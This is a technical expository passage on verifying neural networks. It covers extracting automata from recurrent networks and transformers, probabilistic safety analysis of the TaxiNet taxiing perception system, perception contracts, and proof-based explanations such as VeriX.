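A trained network can serve as the teacher for membership queries, because running it on a string gives the answer. It can't answer an equivalence query, because that covers infinitely many strings. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) approximates the answer with a second, independent model of the network. The method divides the space of state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state of a finite abstraction. If the abstraction and the L* automaton disagree, at least one of them differs from the network.

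For example, suppose L* has proposed the automaton with states "even" and "odd" for the small tanh network, and the abstraction still consists of a single region.

1. The program explores both models together. At the start, h is 1 and the automaton is in "even".
2. After an a, h is −0.964, in the same region as before, but the automaton is in "odd". One region now corresponds to two different states.
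3. The program finds an ending on which "even" and "odd" give different answers. Here the empty ending is enough, so the strings to test are ε and a.
4. It runs the network on both. The network accepts ε and rejects a, as the automaton predicts, so the abstraction is at fault. The program splits the region to separate 1 from −0.964 and starts again.
5. This time it finds no conflict and accepts the automaton.

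If the network had contradicted the automaton at step 4, the string would have gone back to L* as a counterexample. Every counterexample is therefore real, and the final automaton never has more states than the network's behaviour requires. An ordinary split adds one region, but the first is deliberately larger and can create up to 1,024 regions, because a very coarse abstraction tends to agree with a wrong automaton.

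Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two models does not prove that either matches the network. In one experiment, their program accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language.

### Small languages, and errors that testing missed

Weiss and colleagues first tested their extraction method on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven small languages whose automata have at most five states. They trained a network with 100 numbers per layer on each grammar and recovered the correct automaton every time, in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on random languages with five or ten states and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases, the extracted automaton accepted exactly the language the network had been trained on. Most of the other automata agreed with their networks on more than 99% of strings, including strings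 of 1,000 symbols. For comparison, they ran a method from 1996 that divides every dimension of the state space in two before extraction starts. It often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

Balanced parentheses are harder because a finite automaton cannot count open brackets without limit, so the language is not regular. L* produced automata that were correct up to some nesting depth, and nearly every counterexample added one level. Within 400 seconds the automata reached depth 8 and classified 99.98% of the training strings the same way as their networks. When the researchers searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached only depth 2 or 3.

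One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly. The same thing happened with other networks that had made no errors on 20,000 or more training strings and 2,000 test strings:

| Language the network was trained on | String it wrongly accepts | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 25.net | 1.6 s |
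| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | aca11 | 85.4 s |
| Lists in square brackets, without nesting | [0,F | 8.4 s |

For the digits network, L* proposed the automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. A developer who stopped there would have concluded that the network had learned that language, but the search continued and found a counterexample, aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. After 400 seconds the automaton had 118 states. Extraction failed for the email network, where the last automaton had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training strings. The addresses that the network misclassified are still real errors, even though extraction failed.

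Errors can also appear when strings are longer than those in training. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used the correct automaton for a Tomita grammar as the specification and tested networks on strings of 200 symbols. They took strings that a network correctly accepted and changed one symbol, keeping the string in the language. For one simple type of network and one grammar, at least one such change made the network reject the string for about 96% of the accepted strings. Two other types of network had no failures in these tests.

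### Checking the requirement while learning

Verifying one requirement may not take an accurate automaton for the whole network. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check the requirement on every automaton that L* proposes, including the crude early ones. The requirement is an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept.

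If the proposed automaton accepts a forbidden string, the program runs the network on that string. If the network also accepts it, the string is a real violation and the search ends. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and L* uses it to refine the automaton, much as a spurious counterexample led to splitting merged neurons in the ACAS Xu networks. If the proposed automaton accepts no forbidden string, the program samples random strings to look for any that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If it finds none, it reports that the requirement holds.

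That report is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high confidence, a random string has only a small chance of violating the requirement. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both the allowed chance of a violation and the allowed chance of a wrong report at 1 in 2,000. If violations were more common than that, a run of n clean samples would have a probability below (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ, which drops to 1 in 2,000 after about 15,200 samples. The program needs more samples for each new automaton, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. The guarantee applies only to the distribution the strings are drawn from, and violations may be far more common if the inputs in service follow a different one.

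They compared three methods on 30 networks trained on random automata, with 138 requirements in total and a limit of ten minutes per check:

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of violating string | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling alone | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check while learning | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

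Random sampling found the most violations, but its strings were ten times as long as those found by checking during learning, which makes them harder to learn from. Checking during learning also produced much smaller automata, with 26 states on average instead of 319. A loop in a small automaton can lead from one error to a family of related errors. In one case, the violating string was abcee, and abce formed a loop. The network also wrongly accepted every string that repeated abce up to 100 times before the final e. The researchers found such families for 81 of the 109 violations.

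They also trained networks to recognize chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. Using automata with only two states, the program found violations in less than half a second on average. The violating chains had only two people, and the networks had accepted contacts that were not in the data. However, the training chains had 5 to 15 people, so these results are weak evidence about errors on chains of normal length.

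### Merging states

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) build an automaton from a sample of strings, without equivalence queries. They run the network on the strings and build a tree with one state for every prefix. The string abab, for example, gives five states: ε, a, ab, aba and abab. The tree covers only the sampled strings and their prefixes. They then merge two states if both accept or both reject and the network's state vectors for the two prefixes point in nearly the same direction. If the network has learned the language of repeated ab's, then ε, ab and abab merge into one state, and a and aba into another. The merged automaton contains a loop, so it also accepts ababab and all longer repetitions.

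With 300 strings of ten symbols, the method recovered the correct automaton for six of the Tomita grammars in every run. For the seventh, it succeeded in three of five runs and averaged 99.6% accuracy. Merrill and Tsilivis say the merged automaton stays consistent with the network on the sample, but the two conditions don't guarantee this because they ignore what follows each state. If the states reached by a and b merge, and the network accepts aa but rejects ba, the merged automaton accepts both.

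The methods therefore offer quite different guarantees:

| Method | If it reports an error | If it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| L* with a perfect teacher | Certain | Automaton is exact |
| Weiss and colleagues | Certain | No guarantee |
| Khmelnitsky and colleagues | Certain | Probably approximately correct |
| Merrill and Tsilivis | Does not look for errors | No guarantee |

### "Fool's gold"

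In the 1990s, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that an automaton extracted by any method that divides up a network's state space may reflect the observer's choice of regions more than the network. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. Two state vectors in the same region may lead to different outputs for some future inputs, however small the region.

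In one of Kolen's examples, a rule repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. The output is A, B or C, depending on which third of the range the number falls in. Starting from 0.1 and from 0.1001, the outputs agree for ten steps and differ at the eleventh, because the gap doubles each time. Kolen shows the same effect in a recurrent network with three state units, started from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. All the points gave the same output after ten steps, but not after 17. An extraction program would record one state with several possible successors, which would make it hard to determine whether the system was random or just had very many states.

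His second example is a dot on a spinning wheel, observed at regular intervals. If the observer records only "left" or "right", the record consists of runs of r's and l's whose lengths differ by at most one. The records for all rotation speeds together form a context-free language, which a machine with a stack can recognize. If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions, the records form a context-sensitive language, which requires a more powerful machine.

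The first argument is strongest for networks in which small differences grow. In the tanh network they shrink, to about a sixth of their size at each step once h is near 0.96 or −0.96. Merrill and Tsilivis give a reason to expect this more widely. Training tends to push tanh units towards −1 or 1, and a network whose units take only those two values has finitely many states, so it is a finite automaton. They also found it easier to extract an automaton from networks that had kept training after reaching perfect accuracy. Das and Mozer instead designed a network that develops discrete states by clustering its states during training.

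Weiss and colleagues avoid part of the objection because they use regions only to suggest strings, which the network then classifies. A bad partition cannot add false states to their automaton, but it can hide real ones, as the two-state automaton for a five-state language shows. Khmelnitsky and colleagues don't use regions. Wang and colleagues tested a narrower concern, whether clustering depends on the network's initial state vector. For one type of network, the effect became negligible with enough clusters, and 75% of extractions gave the correct automaton, with a low of 50% on one grammar. But the observer chooses the number of clusters, so this result partly supports Kolen.

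For some networks, no finite automaton can be exact. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learn context-free and context-sensitive languages and generalize in ways that no finite automaton can. Kolen accepts extraction as a way of designing an automaton if the engineer then discards the network, as with the verified Pong tree. He objects to treating the automaton as an explanation of the network, but a verifier who wants to keep the network needs the automaton to explain it.

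### Natural language

L* must determine where each letter leads from each state, which is manageable with two letters but not with a vocabulary of words. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, used a collection of news titles with 20,317 different words. An automaton with 40 states would need more than 800,000 transitions for this vocabulary, and they estimate that half of the words occur at most about twice in the data.

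Another method extracts a weighted automaton, which spreads its weight over several states at once. Each word has a matrix that determines how the weight moves between states. To build these matrices, the method clusters the network's outputs into states and counts each word's transitions between them. With three states, if a word leads from state 1 back to state 1 once and to state 2 three times, the first row of its matrix is (0.25, 0.75, 0). Many rows have no counts, so the method fills them in from similar states and lets some of the weight stay where it is. Multiplying the matrices for the words in a sentence gives a score for each label.

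The automaton agreed with the network on 84% of test sentences for news titles in seven categories, and on 94% for comments labelled toxic or harmless. Spreading the weight evenly in the empty rows, without the other improvements, had given 60% and 86%. These automata may help an engineer see broadly how a classifier responds to words, but they approximate the network without an error bound. The two label about one news title in six differently, so a proof about the automaton reveals little about the network.

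### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which attend to all the earlier symbols instead of passing one state vector from each symbol to the next, so they have no obvious state space to divide. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore first approximates the transformer by a system with a continuous state, then applies the method of Weiss and colleagues to that system.

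*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that the resulting automaton matches the intermediate model, which may differ from the transformer. It argues that a transformer that recognizes a regular language must already track the automaton's state in some form, so the intermediate model is unnecessary. It applies queries and counterexamples directly to the transformer and extracts a Moore machine, an automaton that gives an output in every state. This removes one source of error, but large vocabularies remain a problem because L* would have to query every token from every state, and language models have tens of thousands of tokens or more.

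## Taxiing aircraft: replacing camera and network with error probabilities

Unlike an extracted automaton, a camera and a large image network cannot be written down as a short list of states for a model checker to explore. TaxiNet is one such network, part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. From a single camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres (the cross-track error) and its angle to the line in degrees (the heading error). A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position.

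The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because beyond that it has left the taxiway. It must also point no more than 35 degrees away from the line, because beyond that it is difficult to manoeuvre. Like the braking car's minimum distance, both safety limits apply to the whole system, so neither requires defining what a taxiway looks like in pixels.

### Why image input defeats a direct proof

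Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, whereas TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and passes it through 24 layers. A proof that the aircraft stays on the taxiway would have to cover every image the camera could take from every position, in any light or weather, and nobody has a formula that defines that set of images.

The usual proofs about small pixel changes do not cover it either. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, add that many real changes in an image come from a few causes, which such proofs do not capture. Their method models geometric changes explicitly, and they test it on benchmark control tasks.

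*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and network with a table, so the analysis no longer involves images. For each true position of the aircraft, the table gives the probability of each possible estimate. Filling it in only requires running TaxiNet on images whose true positions are known. The table's size depends on the number of different estimates, so a network with more parameters would not need a larger table.

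### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

The table needs a finite number of entries, so the model divides both outputs into bands. The position can be centre (within 1.6 metres of the line), left or right (up to 4.8 metres), or far left or far right (up to 8 metres). The heading can be straight (within about 11.7 degrees), left or right. Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images, and running TaxiNet on them gives a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network mistakes one band for another. This is the matrix for heading:

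| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight, TaxiNet classifies its heading as straight with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, left with probability 2,139/7,035 = 0.304, and right with probability 148/7,035 = 0.021. It classifies left headings correctly far more often than right ones (95.7% against 51.6%), which Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the camera's position.

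They combine this table and a similar one for position with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. PRISM, the model checker that Farooq and Iqbal used for their drones, computes the probability that the aircraft breaks a limit within a chosen number of steps. For 30 steps, this takes less than a tenth of a second.

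### Two wrong turns in a row

The published model is small enough to check one result by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. TaxiNet reads the position as centre with probability 0.842, left with probability 0.010 and right with probability 0.148. The controller should go straight, but it turns right if it believes that the aircraft is

- in the centre and pointing left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.2560, or
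- on the left and pointing straight or left, which has probability 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.0098.

The first action is therefore a right turn with probability 0.2658. In the model, this turn puts the aircraft on the right of the line, pointing right, and a second right turn would take it past 35 degrees. From there, TaxiNet reads the position as centre with probability 0.339 and as left with probability 0.001. It reads the heading as left with probability 0.107 and as straight with probability 0.377. The same two misreadings cause another right turn with probability

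0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368

The probability of both wrong turns is 0.2658 × 0.0368 = 0.0098. Two wrong left turns add about 0.000005, so the probability that the aircraft breaks the heading limit within two control steps is about 0.01.

This is much lower than TaxiNet's error rate because the controller usually gets a chance to recover. After the first wrong turn, it turns left with probability 0.76, which straightens the aircraft. The aircraft can't leave the taxiway in fewer than three actions, and the most likely such sequence is a right turn followed by going straight twice. The probability that it leaves within three actions is about 0.009.

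The model is too coarse for these figures to predict how a real aircraft would behave. Each heading band is about 23 degrees wide, and a single turn moves the aircraft into the next band of both heading and position. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer bands and to validate the models with hardware simulations.

### Rules mined from inside the network

The table doesn't use the network's internal values, but these can help predict when the network is wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran a tool called Prophecy on 5,554 separate images. For each image, the tool recorded the values of 160 neurons near the output and whether the network's estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. It then fitted a decision tree to these records. Each path through the tree that leads to "wrong" gives a rule for predicting an error from neuron values.

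One such rule has eight conditions, one of which is that the value of neuron 85 in the first of these layers is at most −0.998. TaxiNet was wrong on all 755 images that met all eight. A computer can check the conditions while the network runs, but an engineer can't learn from them what is in the picture. The rule only summarizes the sample, and no one has proved that every image meeting the conditions produces a wrong estimate.

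The rules serve as a run-time guard. If an image matches one of them, the system discards it and takes another, and it stops after ten discarded images in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the guard. Among these, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76% and position accuracy from 62.4% to 65.8%.

The guard improves safety more than these averages suggest, because it removes many of the dangerous errors. TaxiNet classifies a right heading as left in 10.7% of all right-heading images, but in 4.8% of those that pass the guard. With the new probabilities, the chance of two wrong right turns falls from 0.0098 to 0.0043.

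The model probably underestimates how often the system has to stop. It gives each new picture the same 17.9% chance of failing, independently of the last, so ten failures in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. But if glare on the lens spoils one picture, it will probably spoil the next one too.

### Confidence intervals up to a horizon of four

The table's entries are estimates from a sample, so the probabilities PRISM computes from them could also be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool, FACT, to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of a violation. FACT derives a formula for this probability, with the table's unknown entries as variables. It then finds the formula's smallest and largest values over the ranges estimated from the counts.

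Both steps quickly become slow to compute. Within a two-hour limit, FACT could not go beyond a horizon of four, which allows only three steering actions in the published code. The intervals were narrower with the guard than without it. But an aircraft makes many more than three steering decisions on its way to the runway, so a journey of realistic length has an estimate but no interval.

The researchers got even this far only by leaving out errors that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet did not read a left heading as right in any of 2,101 images, so the table gives this error a probability of 0. But if the true rate were 0.14%, a sample of that size would still contain no such errors about one time in twenty. In the two-step example, that rate would raise the probability of two wrong left turns from about 0.000005 to 0.0001, which is small compared with 0.01. The unobserved errors also made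 little difference in the one case where FACT could include them.

### Shadows, darkness and other lasting conditions

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in the sample. The analysis also assumes that the images are representative of what the camera will see and remain so over time. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions and call relaxing them a "challenging but important" task.

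The Markov chain adds another assumption, that errors are independent from frame to frame. It draws a new estimate at every step, and the probabilities depend only on where the aircraft is. For the second wrong turn, the model uses 0.0368 whatever caused the first. Suppose instead that one in ten of the first wrong turns came from a shadow that was certain to fool the next frame as well. The probability of two wrong right turns would then be

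0.2658 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0368) = 0.035

which is more than three times the published model's figure, although the confusion matrix might look the same. For simplicity, the model also treats errors in position and heading as independent of each other. A joint table would fix this, but it would have fewer images per entry.

Lighting is a lasting condition that strongly affects TaxiNet. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the Boeing images into bright and dark sets. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and 44 as pointing left, compared with 499 dark images correctly and 621 as pointing left.

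They built a separate table for each condition and joined stretches of 20 steps into sequences. The following figures are worst cases for an aircraft that starts in the centre and pointing straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

| Lighting over 40 steps | Probability of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
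| Chosen at random for each step | 0.307 |

The last row is for the original method, which pools all the images. Its figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark, so an operator relying on it would not learn that the main precaution is to avoid taxiing in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also derive a rule for cases in which nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. Suppose that whenever the aircraft's likely starting positions satisfy some condition φ, a 20-step stretch of either kind breaks a limit with probability at most ε. Suppose also that the aircraft's likely positions after a safe stretch satisfy φ again. Then the probability of breaking a limit in k stretches, in any order, is at most

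1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For a mixture of bright and dark stretches, the smallest ε they report for TaxiNet is 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% for two stretches and 84% for five. For bright stretches alone, ε can be 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten stretches. The rule is most useful when ε is 0, as it is on straight track in their model of a small race car that steers by laser scanner. That car can drive any number of straight segments without a failure.

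They advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so coarse. The method also needs a data set for each condition an expert thinks of, and it draws each frame independently within a condition. It handles sudden changes between listed conditions, but they leave gradual changes, such as dusk, to future work.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measure how far a new environment differs from the old one. They use the kind of convex Markov decision process described in the opening section, with probability intervals wide enough to allow for sampling error. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the probabilities there are to fall inside the same intervals. If the worst-case chance of failure is 5% and the new environment fits the intervals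 with a probability of 90%, an engineer can be 90% confident that the system will fail there at most 5% of the time.

In tests on a synthetic navigation task and on mountain car with a camera, the method distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. It provides a way to tell when a proof no longer applies, which the TaxiNet analysis lacks. But someone first has to operate the system in the new environment and label the results, so the method offers no protection when the system first encounters a new condition such as fog.

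### Deriving what perception must satisfy

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use no data and so avoid these problems. They first check that the controller and the aircraft model are safe if every estimate is correct. Then they allow any estimate, however wrong, and use a program to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to a violation. All other sequences form the weakest assumption, meaning the least that perception must satisfy. The aircraft is guaranteed to stay within its limits if and only if its perception system satisfies this assumption.

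In a version with three position bands, suppose the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, so only a left turn is safe. Of the nine possible estimates, three make the controller turn left: in the centre and pointing right; on the right and pointing straight; and on the right and pointing right. In this situation, the network must return one of those three, although only the last is correct.

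Păsăreanu and colleagues call such requirements local specifications, and they are useful because they separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. If position and heading errors are treated as independent, TaxiNet's measured error rates imply that it gives the correct pair in this situation only 31% of the time but meets the requirement 74% of the time. Developers can test a network against the requirement one image at a time, or train it to meet the requirement instead of the stricter goal of giving the correct pair. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses these specifications to help work out requirements for the network. Local specifications also give certifiers a requirement for the network that engineers can trace to a requirement for the aircraft, which the weights don't provide.

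The second use is as a run-time monitor. The aircraft does not know its true position, so the program also derives an assumption that is stated only in terms of the estimates. With three position bands, the controller and aircraft model have 99 states and the monitor has seven. With 101 bands, they have 92,709 states, the monitor has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

These monitors are so small because every command in the model has exactly one result. A monitor given the starting position and each estimate can therefore calculate each command and the aircraft's true position. Its seven states are the combinations of position and heading that the model aircraft can reach without breaking a limit. The monitor stops the aircraft when the next command would break one. The guarantee covers every possible network and any weather, but it depends entirely on the model of motion. On a real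 taxiway, a gust of wind or a slippery patch would move the aircraft away from the position the monitor had calculated.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the aircraft will have to stop. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated this from the table of error probabilities. The chance that the monitor intervenes approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though it grows much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. Data are therefore still necessary, but an error in them now affects only the estimate of how useful the system is, not the proof of safety.

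### Perception contracts

A perception contract combines the requirement and the evidence in one definition. For each true state x, it specifies a set M(x) of estimates the perception system may return. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it with two conditions. Let h be the perception system, g the controller, f the vehicle's motion, and R a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave.

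- Conformance: in every environment the contract covers, the estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x) for every x in R.
- Correctness: for every x in R and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is also in R.

If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays there. Conformance makes M a sound abstraction of the perception system, like the intervals in the opening section. Correctness is a property of ordinary control software, so a program can prove it. Earlier researchers used such contracts for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flying, but they could only check conformance on samples, because proving it would require the missing formula for what the camera sees.

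*Scenario-based Compositional Verification* adds that an engineer cannot use a contract to determine how safe the system is if the network violates that contract. A table of error probabilities makes this possible, and TaxiNet would need one because it fails the requirement in the example above about one time in four.

Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse while the vehicle is driving. Given an estimate, they calculate the set of true states that could have produced it, then have the controller act on the riskiest one. Suppose the network estimates that the car in front is 30 metres away, but in heavy rain it has given this estimate for true distances from 18 to 35 metres. The controller would then brake as if the distance were 18 metres.

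They tried this in a simulator on 45 cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had broken a safety limit. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. They attribute the 12 failures to breaches of conformance, where the actual state was not in the set of possible true states that a second neural network had learned from data. The method relies on experts to supply a good list of the conditions that matter, such as rain and fog.

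*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also models only the error in the estimate, not the image. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample of past errors into a bound that holds for the next error with a chosen probability. The bound can vary by state, so it can be tighter where the network is more accurate. A standard tool then computes where the vehicle could go if every error stays within its bound. This suits continuous systems better than TaxiNet's coarse bands, but conformal prediction also requires future data to resemble the sample.

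### Modelling the camera instead

The alternative is to keep the real perception network in the proof and replace only the camera, using a second network that generates the image for any given state. Verifiers can then analyse image generation, perception and control together. Earlier researchers did this for taxiing with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce realistic images. The controller used TinyTaxiNet, a small perception network that takes greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels.

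A GAN varies its images through random numbers that have no physical meaning, so it is hard to tell which conditions a proof covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes this variation and generates only one image per state. This makes the analysis easier, but a real camera records many different images from the same place.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the random numbers with a few physical quantities, such as lighting, and give each one a range. A proof then covers every combination of values in those ranges. Their smallest model for the taxiing images, with 50,000 parameters, reproduces unseen frames more accurately than a GAN with 2.76 million. For taxiing, they measured only image quality, because others had already verified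 that system with GAN images.

Akinwande and colleagues studied emergency braking in a simulator, dividing the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With grey images generated by an existing GAN, the best earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. They decided all 10,000 in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. In 550 hours with colour images from their own model, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. They had not yet analysed most of the remaining 1,825.

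Unlike the TaxiNet table, these results do not assume that errors are independent, because the proof allows the worst permitted lighting at every step. They apply only to images the replacement camera can produce. Akinwande and colleagues trained this camera on simulated frames, measured its accuracy on other simulated frames, and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

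## Traffic signs: explaining single decisions with a proof

The TaxiNet analyses had to replace either the image network or the camera because nobody can describe every image an aircraft might record. A proof about a single photograph doesn't need that description. If a network labels a photograph as a "keep right" sign, a verifier can find a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantee the label even when the other pixels change slightly. LIME and SHAP also identify influential features, but they don't guarantee anything about the network's output on other inputs.

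### Sufficient explanations

Let f be a classifier and x the input to explain, with features x₁, x₂ and so on. For an image, the features are the pixels. A set A of features is a sufficient explanation of the decision f(x), within a range ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each i in A, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i

The features in A keep their exact values, while all the others may change at once. The full set of features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so researchers look for a minimal explanation, which some call an abductive explanation, from which no feature can be dropped. For a network that outputs a number instead of a label, the output may change by at most a chosen amount δ.

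If the empty set is sufficient, no change of up to ε can alter the decision, which means the decision is locally robust. When local robustness fails, a sufficient explanation still guarantees that the decision stays the same under changes of up to ε to the features outside the explanation.

A greedy algorithm finds a minimal explanation:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Free one feature, so that it can vary together with those already freed, and ask a verifier whether the decision can change.
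3. If it cannot, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

One pass over the features is enough, because if freeing a feature allows the decision to change, that change is still possible when more features are free.

Consider a classifier with three inputs between 0 and 1 that answers yes when 2a + b + c − 1.5 is above 0. For the case (1, 1, 1) the score is 2.5. Let each free input take any value from 0 to 1, so that ε is 1. The lowest score occurs when every free input is 0:

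| Order | Free inputs | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | 0.5 | a stays free |
| | a, b | −0.5 | b must be fixed |
| | a, c | −0.5 | c must be fixed |
| c, b, a | c | 1.5 | c stays free |
| | c, b | 0.5 | b stays free |
| | c, b, a | −1.5 | a must be fixed |

The first order gives the explanation {b, c} and the second gives {a}. Both are minimal, although one is twice as large as the other, so a decision can have more than one correct explanation of this kind. The explanation also depends on the range. With ε = 0.7, fixing any one of the three inputs is enough. With ε = 0.6, the score cannot fall below 0.1 even if all three vary, so the explanation is empty.

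### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input within ε of the original that receives a different decision. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows how these inputs determine the explanations. In the example above, setting a and b to 0 changes the answer to no, so every sufficient explanation must fix a or b. Setting a and c to 0 also changes it, so every sufficient explanation must fix a or c. The sets {a, b} and {a, c} are the smallest groups of inputs that can change this decision and are called contrastive explanations.

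The two minimal ways to choose at least one input from each group are to choose a alone or to choose b and c together. These are the two sufficient explanations from the table. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this correspondence holds in general and in reverse, so a program can use either kind of explanation to list the other. With hundreds of pixels, however, there may be far too many explanations to list.

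The link also lets engineers compute explanations with existing robustness tools. The tool must be able to hold chosen features fixed, report only real adversarial examples, and find one whenever one exists. The greedy algorithm then needs at most one query per feature. If the tool runs out of time on a query, the algorithm keeps the feature being tested fixed. The explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

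Huang and Marques-Silva tried this with Marabou on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU neurons each. Earlier methods, which let the free features take any value, had handled only a few tens of neurons. Each explanation took five queries, one each for the distance, the two angles and the two speeds. An engineer can understand an explanation made of these quantities more easily than one made of pixels.

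### VeriX on digits and traffic signs

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the greedy algorithm to images, again with Marabou as the verifier. To choose the order, it uses a quick test that alters each pixel on its own and measures how far the network's confidence in its answer falls. It then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. The test sets pixels to zero for traffic signs but inverts their brightness for handwritten digits, because most of the background there is already black. The ranking is a heuristic, much like a saliency map, but a poor ranking can only make the explanation larger, not false.

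They compared VeriX with LIME and with Anchors, a method that divides an image into segments and uses sampling to look for segments that almost guarantee the decision. The digits come from the MNIST collection and have 784 pixels each. The signs come from the GTSRB collection and have 1,024. The table gives averages:

| Method | Digits: pixels in explanation | Digits: time | Signs: pixels in explanation | Signs: time |
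|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive first | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 s | 384 | 814 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

VeriX's explanations are the smallest and the only ones with a proof, but they take much longer to compute. To test Anchors, the researchers placed each of its explanations over other images from the same collection 1,000 times. The label stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 signs. In one case, the network labeled a "keep right" sign on a new background "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

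Wu and colleagues report 100% for VeriX on the same measure, but that comparison is unfair to Anchors. VeriX's proofs only cover changes to the free pixels of at most 5% of the brightness range for digits and 0.5% for signs. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, 0.5% is about one level. A new background changes the free pixels far more than that, so the proofs do not show that VeriX's explanations would pass the test that Anchors failed.

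In the explanations for digits, many of the pixels that had to stay fixed were in the black background, which a person might not expect. For each pixel it cannot free, the verifier returns a counterexample that shows which digit that pixel helps rule out. In an image of a 1, some background pixels had to stay dark to rule out an 8, and others to rule out a 5 or a 2. The network therefore relies on the empty background as well as the strokes.

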